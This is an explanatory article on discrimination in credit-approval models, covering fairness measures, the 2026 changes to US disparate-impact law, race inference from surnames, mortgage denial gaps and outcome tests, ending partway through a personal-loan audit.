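# Finding and correcting discriminatory or unexpected rejections in credit-approval models, and whether removing training label errors helps

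## How credit-approval models work and what counts as discrimination

A credit-approval model is a statistical model that uses a loan or credit card application to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders build these models from records of past customers and use them to approve or reject new applicants, often in seconds and without a loan officer reading the application. If a lender's records wrongly list many borrowers from one group as defaulters, a model trained on those records will tend to reject later applicants from that group, including people who would have repaid.

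Researchers have tried to repair credit-approval models by deleting, correcting or reweighting the training data. They may call a repair successful because the model became more accurate, because the gap between two groups shrank, or because real applicants got fairer decisions. Evidence that a model became more accurate is not enough to show that applicants were treated more fairly. To tell these claims apart, readers need to know what happens to an application and what counts as discrimination in statistics and in law.

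### One application, step by step

When someone applies for a $6,000 personal loan, the lender first turns the application into input features: income, existing debts, the age of the oldest account, the share of available card credit in use, and the number of payments missed in the past two years. Some of these come from the form, and most of the rest come from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders.

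The model learns from earlier loans. For each one, the lender kept the features as they stood on the day of the application and attached a training label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The label is usually default within a fixed period. A typical definition counts borrowers as defaulters if they fall 90 days behind at any point in the first 12 or 24 months. The fixed period means that every loan is observed for the same length of time, and that the lender doesn't have to wait five years to label a five-year loan. However, a borrower who stops paying in month 25 is recorded as a good one. Some models learn from past approvals and denials instead, so they imitate the people who made those decisions, including their prejudices.

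In logistic regression, long the standard method in credit scoring, training means finding a weight for each feature in the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. The left-hand side is the "log-odds" of default. Training picks the weights that give high probabilities to the past loans labeled as defaults and low ones to the rest. Many lenders now prefer gradient-boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees pick up combinations of features that a weighted sum misses, but they are much harder to interpret.

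Suppose the formula gives this applicant a 14% probability of default. This probability is the score, though many lenders convert it to a points scale on which higher is safer. Whether 14% is too high depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Say it earns $500 and loses $4,500. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when 500 × (1 − p) = 4,500 × p, which gives p = 10%. It sets its cutoff at 10%, approving applicants below that and rejecting those above it, so it rejects this applicant.

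In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), then requires the lender to send the applicant an "adverse action notice" that either gives the main reasons for the rejection or tells the applicant how to get them. With a logistic regression, the lender can find these reasons by comparing each of the applicant's features with a reference, such as the average approved borrower, and listing the features that raised the estimate most. For example, if the missed payments added 0.5 to the log-odds, the estimate would have been 9% without them and the lender would have approved the loan, so the lender gives "recent missed payments" as a reason.

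The letter may be accurate, but it covers only this applicant's features. The applicant cannot learn from it that the weight on missed payments is too large because the lender mislabeled some old loans, or that the model rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Detecting that difference in rejection rates requires comparing groups.

### Four ways to compare two groups

In a hypothetical example, we know whether each applicant would repay a loan, including those the lender rejects. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. The lender approves 700 of the 1,000, and 650 of those approved repay. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 would repay. The lender approves 450, and 420 of those repay.

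Statisticians use four main measures to compare the groups. Demographic parity means equal approval rates. Equal opportunity means equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. Predictive parity means equal repayment rates among approved applicants. Calibration means that predicted default rates match observed default rates within each group, and it concerns the scores as well as the decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model in this example gives only two scores, a 7% chance of default for everyone above the bar and 50% for everyone below it.

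| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approved ÷ all applicants | 700 / 1,000 = 70% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| Equal opportunity | approved and would repay ÷ all who would repay | 650 / 800 = 81% | 420 / 700 = 60% |
| Predictive parity | approved and repaid ÷ approved | 650 / 700 = 92.9% | 420 / 450 = 93.3% |
| Calibration at a score of 7% | defaults ÷ applicants with that score | 50 / 700 = 7.1% | 30 / 450 = 6.7% |
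| Calibration at a score of 50% | defaults ÷ applicants with that score | 150 / 300 = 50.0% | 270 / 550 = 49.1% |

Predictive parity and calibration both nearly hold, so a lender could fairly claim from those rows that its scores mean the same thing in both groups. Yet a creditworthy applicant has an 81% chance of approval in group A and only a 60% chance in group B.

Both can be true because the 50% score groups together people who would repay and people who would not. In group A, 30% of applicants get that score, compared with 55% in group B. Most of the rejected applicants who would have repaid are therefore in group B, 280 compared with 150 in group A.

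A short identity makes the same point more generally. Among approved borrowers,

repaid : defaulted = (would repay : would default, among all applicants) × (share of good applicants approved ÷ share of bad applicants approved)

For group A this gives 4 × (0.8125 ÷ 0.25) = 13, and for group B it gives 2.33 × (0.60 ÷ 0.10) = 14. Group B starts from worse odds of repayment, 7 to 3 compared with 4 to 1 for group A. Its approved borrowers repay about as reliably as group A's only because the lender approves 10% of its future defaulters, compared with 25% of group A's. When a score separates repayers from defaulters imperfectly, rejecting more defaulters also means rejecting more people who would have repaid.

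The lender could close the equal-opportunity gap by approving about 149 more good borrowers from the 550 people it rejected in group B. Since it cannot use its model to tell them from the people who would default, it would have to approve about 292 people, of whom about 143 would default. Repayment among group B's approved borrowers would fall from 93% to about 77%, so the lender would no longer meet predictive parity.

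A model could still satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity if it approved 81% of group B's good applicants and only about 15% of its bad ones. It would have to separate good applicants from bad in group B better than the present model does, and better than it does in group A. The main appeal of cleaning training labels is that, if wrong labels are making the score less accurate for group B, correcting them might improve it enough that the lender would not have to trade one measure for the other. Correcting labels won't remove inaccuracy that comes from something else, such as thin credit files.

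People disagree about which measure matters most, partly because some take the lender's position and others the applicant's. Predictive parity suits a lender who wants each approved loan to carry the same risk, while equal opportunity suits an applicant who would have repaid but was rejected. Demographic parity ignores repayment, which is a defect if the recorded differences in repayment between groups are real, but an advantage if they come from bad data.

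A lender that knows its applicants' groups can calculate approval rates, and repayment rates among approved borrowers, from its own records. It cannot count the 800 and the 700, because it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The lender therefore cannot directly check the repayment-based measure that fails badly in this example.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

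Lawyers do not use any of these four measures as the definition of discrimination. American law has instead recognized two kinds.

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, one such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination in lending. A lender that feeds race into its model does this, and so does one that sets different cutoffs for men and women. (Age is a partial exception. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use it, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.)

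Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups that results from a rule neutral on its face. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for jobs where neither had been shown to relate to performance. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the Court did not require proof that the company intended this.

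Until this year, the official commentary on Regulation B extended the idea to credit. Under that commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means with a less disparate effect. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the old wording.

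In the example above, a plaintiff would start with the approval rates of 70% and 45%, or with the adverse impact ratio, which is 45% divided by 70%, or 0.64. The lender would reply that it has to avoid defaults, that its model predicts them, and that about 93% of approved borrowers in each group repay. The plaintiff could still win by showing that another model would serve the lender equally well while rejecting fewer of group B's 280 good applicants. This is one reason lenders search for less discriminatory models.

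A lender that approves 292 extra applicants in group B because of their group commits disparate treatment, but if it leaves the model unchanged, it may face a disparate-impact claim. Improving the model for everyone, with better features or cleaner labels, looks like the safest option. However, some label-cleaning methods use group membership to decide which labels to change, which raises the question of disparate treatment again when the training data is prepared.

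### United States law as of December 2026

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised rights under consumer credit law. From 1977, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for the regulation since 2011, published a final rule removing that test (91 Fed. Reg. 21620). The rule took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

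Under the new text of Regulation B, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Disparate treatment remains illegal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, points out that deliberately using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex also remains illegal. But a lender whose model excludes a group by accident, for instance because of bad labels, no longer breaks Regulation B.

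The CFPB explained its reasoning at length in its November 2025 Federal Register proposal, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), and changed little in the final version. Its main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of phrase about consequences that the Supreme Court has usually pointed to when allowing disparate-impact claims. Employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 regulation, relied only on congressional committee reports, and the CFPB gives those less weight than the statute's text.

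The Bureau also argued that fear of disparate-impact claims may lead lenders to track applicants' race and sex and adjust their policies to reach particular results for particular groups, which ECOA was meant to prevent. It said lenders may also avoid new or cheaper ways of lending whose effects they cannot predict. The Bureau suggested that a law requiring lenders to balance outcomes by race might be unconstitutional, but it drew no conclusion.

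*Inclusive Communities* (2015) weakens the textual argument that ECOA doesn't permit disparate-impact claims. In that case, the Supreme Court held that such claims are also allowed under section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and similar transactions. Like ECOA, that section forbids discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling and relied on *Harris*, a 1979 case in which the disputed words were right next to a clause about effects. ECOA has no such clause nearby. The distinction is fair, but it gives opposite meanings to two very similar bans on lending discrimination that apply to the same mortgage.

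NCLC argues that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended ECOA in 1976, and a Senate report from that year names the case as a guide for applying the Act. Federal agencies jointly endorsed disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994, and Congress has amended the law several times without objecting. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows these claims, so it remains unsettled whether decades of consistent practice and a clear committee report can make up for a phrase that the statute lacks.

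The CFPB had little evidence about the practical effects of its Regulation B overhaul. According to the GAO, the Bureau expects lower compliance costs for lenders but has no data to quantify them, and it accepts that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports roughly 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed.

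Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies that test lending models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and briefing runs until January 12, 2027. Writers at the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor expect the case to reach the Supreme Court and think its majority may well agree with the Bureau.

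The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, in the federal court for Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, lists the three changes they challenge: the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrictions on special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a program.

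For now, a lender's exposure to disparate-impact claims depends on which loans it offers and where. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, and it still allows these claims because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts, as Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains. Withdrawing the regulations would not undo the Supreme Court's ruling, but it would leave plaintiffs and lenders without the department's rules on who has to prove what.

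Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. Outside researchers will have less data to work with, because on May 1 the CFPB issued a separate rule that removed pricing and the reasons for denial from what small-business lenders must report (CFPB's regulation page, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

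For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the remaining disparate-impact claims come mostly from state law. Illinois has gone furthest this year, with a law covering loans and credit cards that its governor signed on July 31 and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), a lender may not use criteria with a discriminatory effect unless they are necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and the defense fails if another practice could serve that interest. This test is close to the one the CFPB has just abandoned. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026), state human rights investigators can pursue a lender alongside the usual financial examiners.

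Other states have relied mainly on existing laws. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office). They maintain that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite civil rights statutes, and that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable.

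California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen the state's own fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a proposed Fair Lending Examination Act under which state officials would inspect the records of banks, credit unions and residential mortgage lenders at least every four years. Regular inspections matter because an examiner can see a lender's whole pattern of approvals, while a rejected applicant sees only their own letter.

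States had begun applying these laws to AI lending before the federal rule changed. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over its AI underwriting model, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use credit-approval models. It classes AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individual people as high-risk, as the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope notes. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. Article 10 also requires their training data, including labels, to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

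The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the date for this category to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterward. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting the new requirements. Such a bank will want to establish how much retraining on corrected labels would count as a substantial modification before it starts correcting labels.

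The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. To compare approval rates by ethnicity, an auditor needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, and European data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends that permission to others where the processing is strictly necessary, with safeguards such as access controls and prompt deletion. A company must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would be enough, and the amendment itself does not require anyone to test for bias.

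## Measuring gaps in approval rates between groups

Auditors usually start with approval rates, because a lender has a decision on record for every applicant, including those who never got a loan. They divide the protected group's approval rate by the reference group's to get the adverse impact ratio, which was 0.64 in the earlier example of groups A and B.

### The ratio, the score difference and the significance test

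Auditors often compare the adverse impact ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" benchmark from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and agencies may disregard larger differences based on small numbers. Lenders and their auditors borrowed the benchmark from employment law, and neither ECOA nor Regulation B contains it.

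The guidelines are losing their official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review.

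Unlike the adverse impact ratio, the standardized mean difference does not depend on where the lender sets its cutoff, because it compares the scores themselves. An auditor subtracts one group's average score from the other's and divides by the standard deviation of all applicants' scores, which measures how widely they spread. In the example, the average predicted default rate is 19.9% in group A and 30.7% in group B, and the standard deviation is 21.3 percentage points, so the difference is about half a standard deviation.

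A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap. The auditor divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, and by convention takes a result above about 2 seriously. In the example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between approval rates of 70% and 45% is about 11 standard errors. With only 20 in each group, 14 approvals against 9 would give the same ratio of 0.64, but the gap would be 1.6 standard errors. In very large samples, even a tiny gap can pass the test. With a million applicants in each group, approval rates of 70.0% and 69.8% differ by three standard errors, though the ratio is 0.997 and few people would call the gap important.

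### Inferring race from surnames and addresses

To calculate any of these figures, an auditor must know which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but auto lenders and most other US lenders generally are not allowed to (CFPB, 2014). As a substitute, the CFPB used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group.

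Take an applicant whose surname belongs to Black people 60% of the time and to White people 40% of the time. The applicant lives in an area that is twice as common among Black as among White people, meaning that the share of all Black Americans who live there is twice the share of all White Americans who do. BISG multiplies the surname probabilities by these relative frequencies and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

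P(Black) = (0.60 × 2) / (0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 75%

The area can still be mostly White. If the country had 40 million Black and 200 million White people, an area with 800 Black and 2,000 White residents would fit the description. The multiplication also assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is false for surnames that cluster in particular regions.

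An auditor can use the 75% as a weight, counting the applicant as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a White one. Alternatively, the auditor can give each applicant a single label, either the most likely group or any group whose probability passes a threshold such as 80%. If the auditor uses a threshold, applicants with no group above it are dropped. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of an online lender, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used weights, then repeated their analysis with most-likely labels and got similar results.

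### How inferred race distorts a gap

The two methods do not always agree, and both can be badly wrong even when every BISG probability is right. Suppose two neighborhoods have 100 applicants each. In the first, 75 are Black and 25 are White, and BISG gives each applicant a 75% chance of being Black. In the second, 25 are Black and 75 are White, and BISG gives each applicant a 25% chance of being Black.

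One lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants in each of two neighborhoods. Another ignores race but approves 60% of all applicants in the first neighborhood and 80% in the second.

| | True gap | Gap using weights | Gap using most-likely labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that decides by race | 20 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Lender that decides by neighborhood | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |

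The first lender approves 65 people in the first neighborhood and 75 in the second. Weighting splits each neighborhood's approvals between the races in proportion to their numbers, which erases any difference between Black and White neighbors. Only the difference between neighborhoods remains, so the estimated gap is a quarter of the true one. For the second lender, neighbors of different races have the same chance of approval, so weighting gives the right answer, while single labels double the gap. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of lender it is can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

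Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) note in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that earlier research had shown both thresholds and weights to be "inconsistent", which means the estimate can stay wrong however many applications the auditor collects.

In 2014 the CFPB reported high correlations between BISG and mortgage applicants' self-reported ethnicity. According to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), the CFPB then used BISG to examine the interest markups car dealers added to loans, which led to substantial fines for some auto lenders. Auto lenders immediately criticized the method.

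BISG did much worse among small-business owners. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared its predictions with the race that borrowers reported when they took government-backed loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. When BISG classified borrowers as Black or not, it made more than twice as many errors as it correctly identified Black borrowers. Its correlation with self-reported race was only 0.52. Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery, so surnames are less useful for identifying Black people than for identifying Hispanic or Asian people.

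Greenwald and colleagues tested how much these errors matter for approvals using about 12,000 applicants from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace for business loans. Lendio had no record of race, so they matched applicants to LinkedIn photographs, classified the faces with a machine-learning model and checked the results by hand. Among the pandemic borrowers, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported race. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points using the photographs and 1.3 points using BISG, so BISG understated the gap by 43%.

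Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may have learned to satisfy regulators by approving applicants whom BISG classifies as Black but who are not. Their data are consistent with this, but the example above shows that misclassification can shrink a gap even if lenders don't do this. Their sample also includes only applicants with usable LinkedIn photographs, whom BISG may classify more or less accurately than other borrowers.

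BISG's errors also vary with income and education. It is more likely to misclassify other people as Black in poorer areas with larger Black populations, and to misclassify Black people as non-Black when they are better educated or live in richer areas. A lender that serves mainly prosperous Black customers can therefore look worse than it is. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators used applicants' actual race to evaluate lenders, lending to Black borrowers would rise, but loans would also shift toward richer areas.

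### Raw and adjusted gaps

Even a perfectly measured gap in approval rates may reflect differences in creditworthiness. Auditors therefore use regression to compare applicants who look alike on paper. A simple version is

denied = a + d × Black + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × debt-to-income ratio + …

Here "denied" is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, "Black" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White applicants, and the other variables are controls. Without controls, d is the raw gap, the difference between the two groups' denial rates. With controls, d is the adjusted gap, the difference that remains between applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

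Suppose a lender denies 10% of applicants with high credit scores and 50% of those with low ones, whatever their race. If 80% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants have high scores, the lender denies 18% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The raw gap in denial rates is 12 percentage points, and the gap after adjusting for credit score is zero.

An auditor without the credit scores would see the full 12-point gap and might take it for racial bias. A missing control can also hide bias. Black applicants at some lender might have larger savings than White applicants with similar scores. If the lender took savings into account, an auditor who left them out would understate how differently the lender treated the two groups.

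Adding every available control can hide discrimination, because discrimination may have shaped the controls. Suppose loan officers help White applicants document their overtime pay but don't help Black applicants. The Black applicants' recorded incomes are then too low and their debt-to-income ratios too high, so the lender denies more of them. A regression that controls for the ratio shows no gap, because the ratio accounts for those denials, even though the officers treated people differently because of race. Using a model's own score as a control carries a similar risk. If wrong training labels made the score understate group B's creditworthiness, comparing applicants with equal scores hides the error the auditor is looking for.

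### Denial gaps in US mortgages

Most mortgage records state the applicant's race, so researchers usually don't have to infer it, and since 2018 lenders have had to report credit scores and other underwriting details. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses the confidential version of these records to measure how much of the denial gap remains after adjustment. The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, about 13% of which did not state the applicant's race.

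Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The approval rates were 82% and 92%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.89. The market as a whole passes the four-fifths benchmark, even though lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often. When lenders approve most applicants, a ratio of approval rates can make a large difference in denials look small.

All the applications had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, which recommend whether to approve a loan. These systems are not allowed to use race or neighborhood. Lenders do not have to follow the recommendations and often set stricter standards. Bhutta and colleagues first controlled only for the recommendation, then added credit score, loan size relative to the home's value, debt-to-income ratio, income, county,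 month, lender and several other factors.

| Denial gap with White applicants, in percentage points | Raw | Same automated recommendation | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Hispanic applicants | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Asian applicants | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The controls account for more than three-quarters of the gap for Black applicants, whose credit scores averaged about 40 points lower than White applicants'. They slightly widen the gap for Asian applicants, who had higher average credit scores than White applicants, so the raw gap understated how much more often lenders denied Asian applicants than similar White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues could explain little of the disparities using only the fields available before 2018, which lacked credit scores and the other newly reported details.

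To check for missing controls, they also ran the same regression on the automated recommendations, which did not use race as an input. The systems recommended against Black applicants more often by 8.5 points before adjustment and 1.5 points after it. The remaining 1.5 points must therefore reflect factors that the systems considered but the mortgage records left out, such as cash reserves. The corresponding gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were close to zero.

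Lenders might also weigh such unrecorded factors more heavily than the automated systems do. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants, given the applicants' recorded characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger adjusted gaps for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.63. The gap averaged 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the most lenient third. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that their adjusted gaps of 1 to 2 points overstate the role of disparate treatment.

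That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it. A lender that often overrides favorable recommendations has more chances to do so unfairly. Lenders frequently attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a separate survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. Poorer service could therefore cause some of the denials. But the adjusted gap for Black applicants was larger at online lenders, where prejudice in face-to-face dealings should matter less.

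Bhutta and colleagues tested the income problem by comparing the incomes that borrowers reported in the survey with those that lenders had recorded. Lenders were no more likely to understate minority borrowers' incomes than other borrowers'. But the survey left out rejected applicants, whom an understated income would have hurt most. The study also did not set out to test for disparate impact. A lender's extra requirements could still exclude more Black applicants without good reason, particularly on loans where the government bears most of the default risk.

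### Why this regression finds no effect of race in a race-blind model

Human underwriters can treat two identical applications differently, and a regression with good controls can detect it. But a model that does not use race gives identical applications identical scores. If the auditor controls for every feature the model uses, in the same way the model uses it, race explains no further difference in the decisions, and d is zero. Coots and colleagues point out that this result is correct but covers only the direct effect of race, so the model may still misjudge a group's risk.

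In practice, d may not be exactly zero even when the model has no access to race. The auditor may lack some of the features the model uses, as Bhutta and colleagues did with the automated systems, or may fit a simple equation to a model that combines features in complicated ways. Either can leave a gap that looks like an effect of race.

The adjusted gap would be zero even if bad labels had distorted the model. Suppose a lender's records wrongly list many repaid loans from one finance company as defaults, and people in group B borrowed from that company more often. The model learns to reject anyone with such a loan. It treats applicants with such a loan the same in both groups, so the adjusted gap is zero, but most of the creditworthy people it wrongly rejects for this reason belong to group B. Their rejections lower the adverse impact ratio, but we can't tell from the ratio alone whether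 rejected applicants would have repaid.

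## Testing whether a gap reflects the model's error or a difference in risk

A low adverse impact ratio could mean that a lender rejects creditworthy people in one group, or that more people in that group would default. Repayment records help distinguish these explanations. If a lender holds a group to a stricter standard, it approves only that group's safest applicants, so they should repay more reliably than other borrowers or earn the lender more money. The economist Gary Becker proposed this check, now known as an outcome test, in 1957.

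A lender can hold a group to a stricter standard without setting a separate cutoff for it. Suppose a model predicts an 11% chance of default for women whose real chance is 8%, but scores men correctly. If the lender rejects everyone who scores above 10%, it rejects these women and approves equally risky men. A regression that controls for every feature in the model would find no effect of sex, but an outcome test might detect the error.

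### Why average default rates can mislead

The simplest outcome test compares default rates between groups of approved borrowers. But each group's average includes very safe borrowers, whom the lender would approve under almost any standard, while the cutoff matters only to people near it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that repayment rates can therefore differ between groups even without discrimination.

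Suppose a lender knows every applicant's chance of default exactly, and two groups of 1,000 people apply.

| Chance of default | Applicants in group C | Applicants in group D |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 100 |
| 6% | 200 | 300 |
| 8% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 400 |

With a cutoff of 10% for everyone, the lender approves 800 people in group C, of whom 30 (3.75%) default, and 600 in group D, of whom 36 (6%) default. Someone who looked only at these default rates would conclude that the lender was stricter with group C.

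Now suppose the lender starts discriminating against group D by lowering that group's cutoff to 7%. It rejects the 200 people with an 8% risk, and group D's default rate falls to 5%. That is still higher than group C's, so comparing default rates makes the lender appear to favor group D, even though it is discriminating against that group.

Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve this by estimating each group's cutoff and risk distribution together. Gaebler and Goel object in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) that the result then depends on the shape the auditor assumes for the risk distribution, and that the data alone cannot determine that shape.

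### Combining approval and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a test that needs only each group's approval rate and repayment rate. It finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's approved borrowers repay more often. In the example, group C has an 80% approval rate and a 3.75% default rate throughout.

| Cutoff for group D | Group D approved | Group D defaults | Verdict from default rates alone | Verdict from the combined test |
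|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as for group C | 60% | 6% | Stricter with C (wrong) | None |
| 7% | 40% | 5% | Stricter with C (wrong) | None |
| 3% | 10% | 2% | Stricter with D (right) | Stricter with D (right) |

The combined test makes no false accusation here, but it misses the discrimination at a cutoff of 7%.

The test is reliable because an auditor who sees that group D has both a lower approval rate and a lower default rate doesn't need to know which group is riskier. If group D is riskier, its borrowers would default more often under equal cutoffs, so a lower default rate means the lender must be using a stricter cutoff for them. If group D is safer, it would have a higher approval rate under equal cutoffs, so a lower approval rate also implies a stricter cutoff.

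The argument assumes that as risk rises, group D's share of applicants either never falls or never rises. (In the example, it rises from 17% to 67%.) This assumption can fail when a lender can judge one group's risk much better than the other's. Gaebler and Goel construct a case in which a lender applies a single cutoff to both groups. The lender approves 38% of the group that is easier to judge, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other group, of whom 62% repay. The combined test wrongly indicates discrimination against the first group. This matters in credit because thin files or bad records can make one group's risk harder to estimate.

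Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on data from an online lender, law schools, courts and the police, and found that it roughly held. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of cutoffs. When the combined test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always right, whereas the simple outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that decision-makers had favored. However, the combined test was inconclusive more often when the groups differed more in average risk, which is when people are most likely to disagree about what a gap means.

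Any outcome test also needs accurate outcomes. If a lender's records wrongly list many of group D's repaid loans as defaults, group D's borrowers will seem to repay badly, and the test may not detect that the lender is too strict with them. The label bias that causes unfair rejections can therefore also keep an auditor from detecting them.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues compared profits instead of default rates. A lender that sets an interest rate for each borrower can charge riskier people more. If it estimates risk correctly and has to compete for customers, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, even if the groups default at different rates. Higher returns from one group suggest that the lender is charging that group more than its risk justifies.

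The audit covered 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform issued in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision, and the auditors had all the features that the platform's model used. The platform had inferred borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names.

Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which a loan's repayments exactly cover the money lent. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid by a single payment of $1,080 a year later has a return of 8%. The table gives the returns and the results of two further steps explained below.

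| Borrowers | Annual return | Rebuilt model's estimate of their risk | Change in approval rate if the model used race and sex | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

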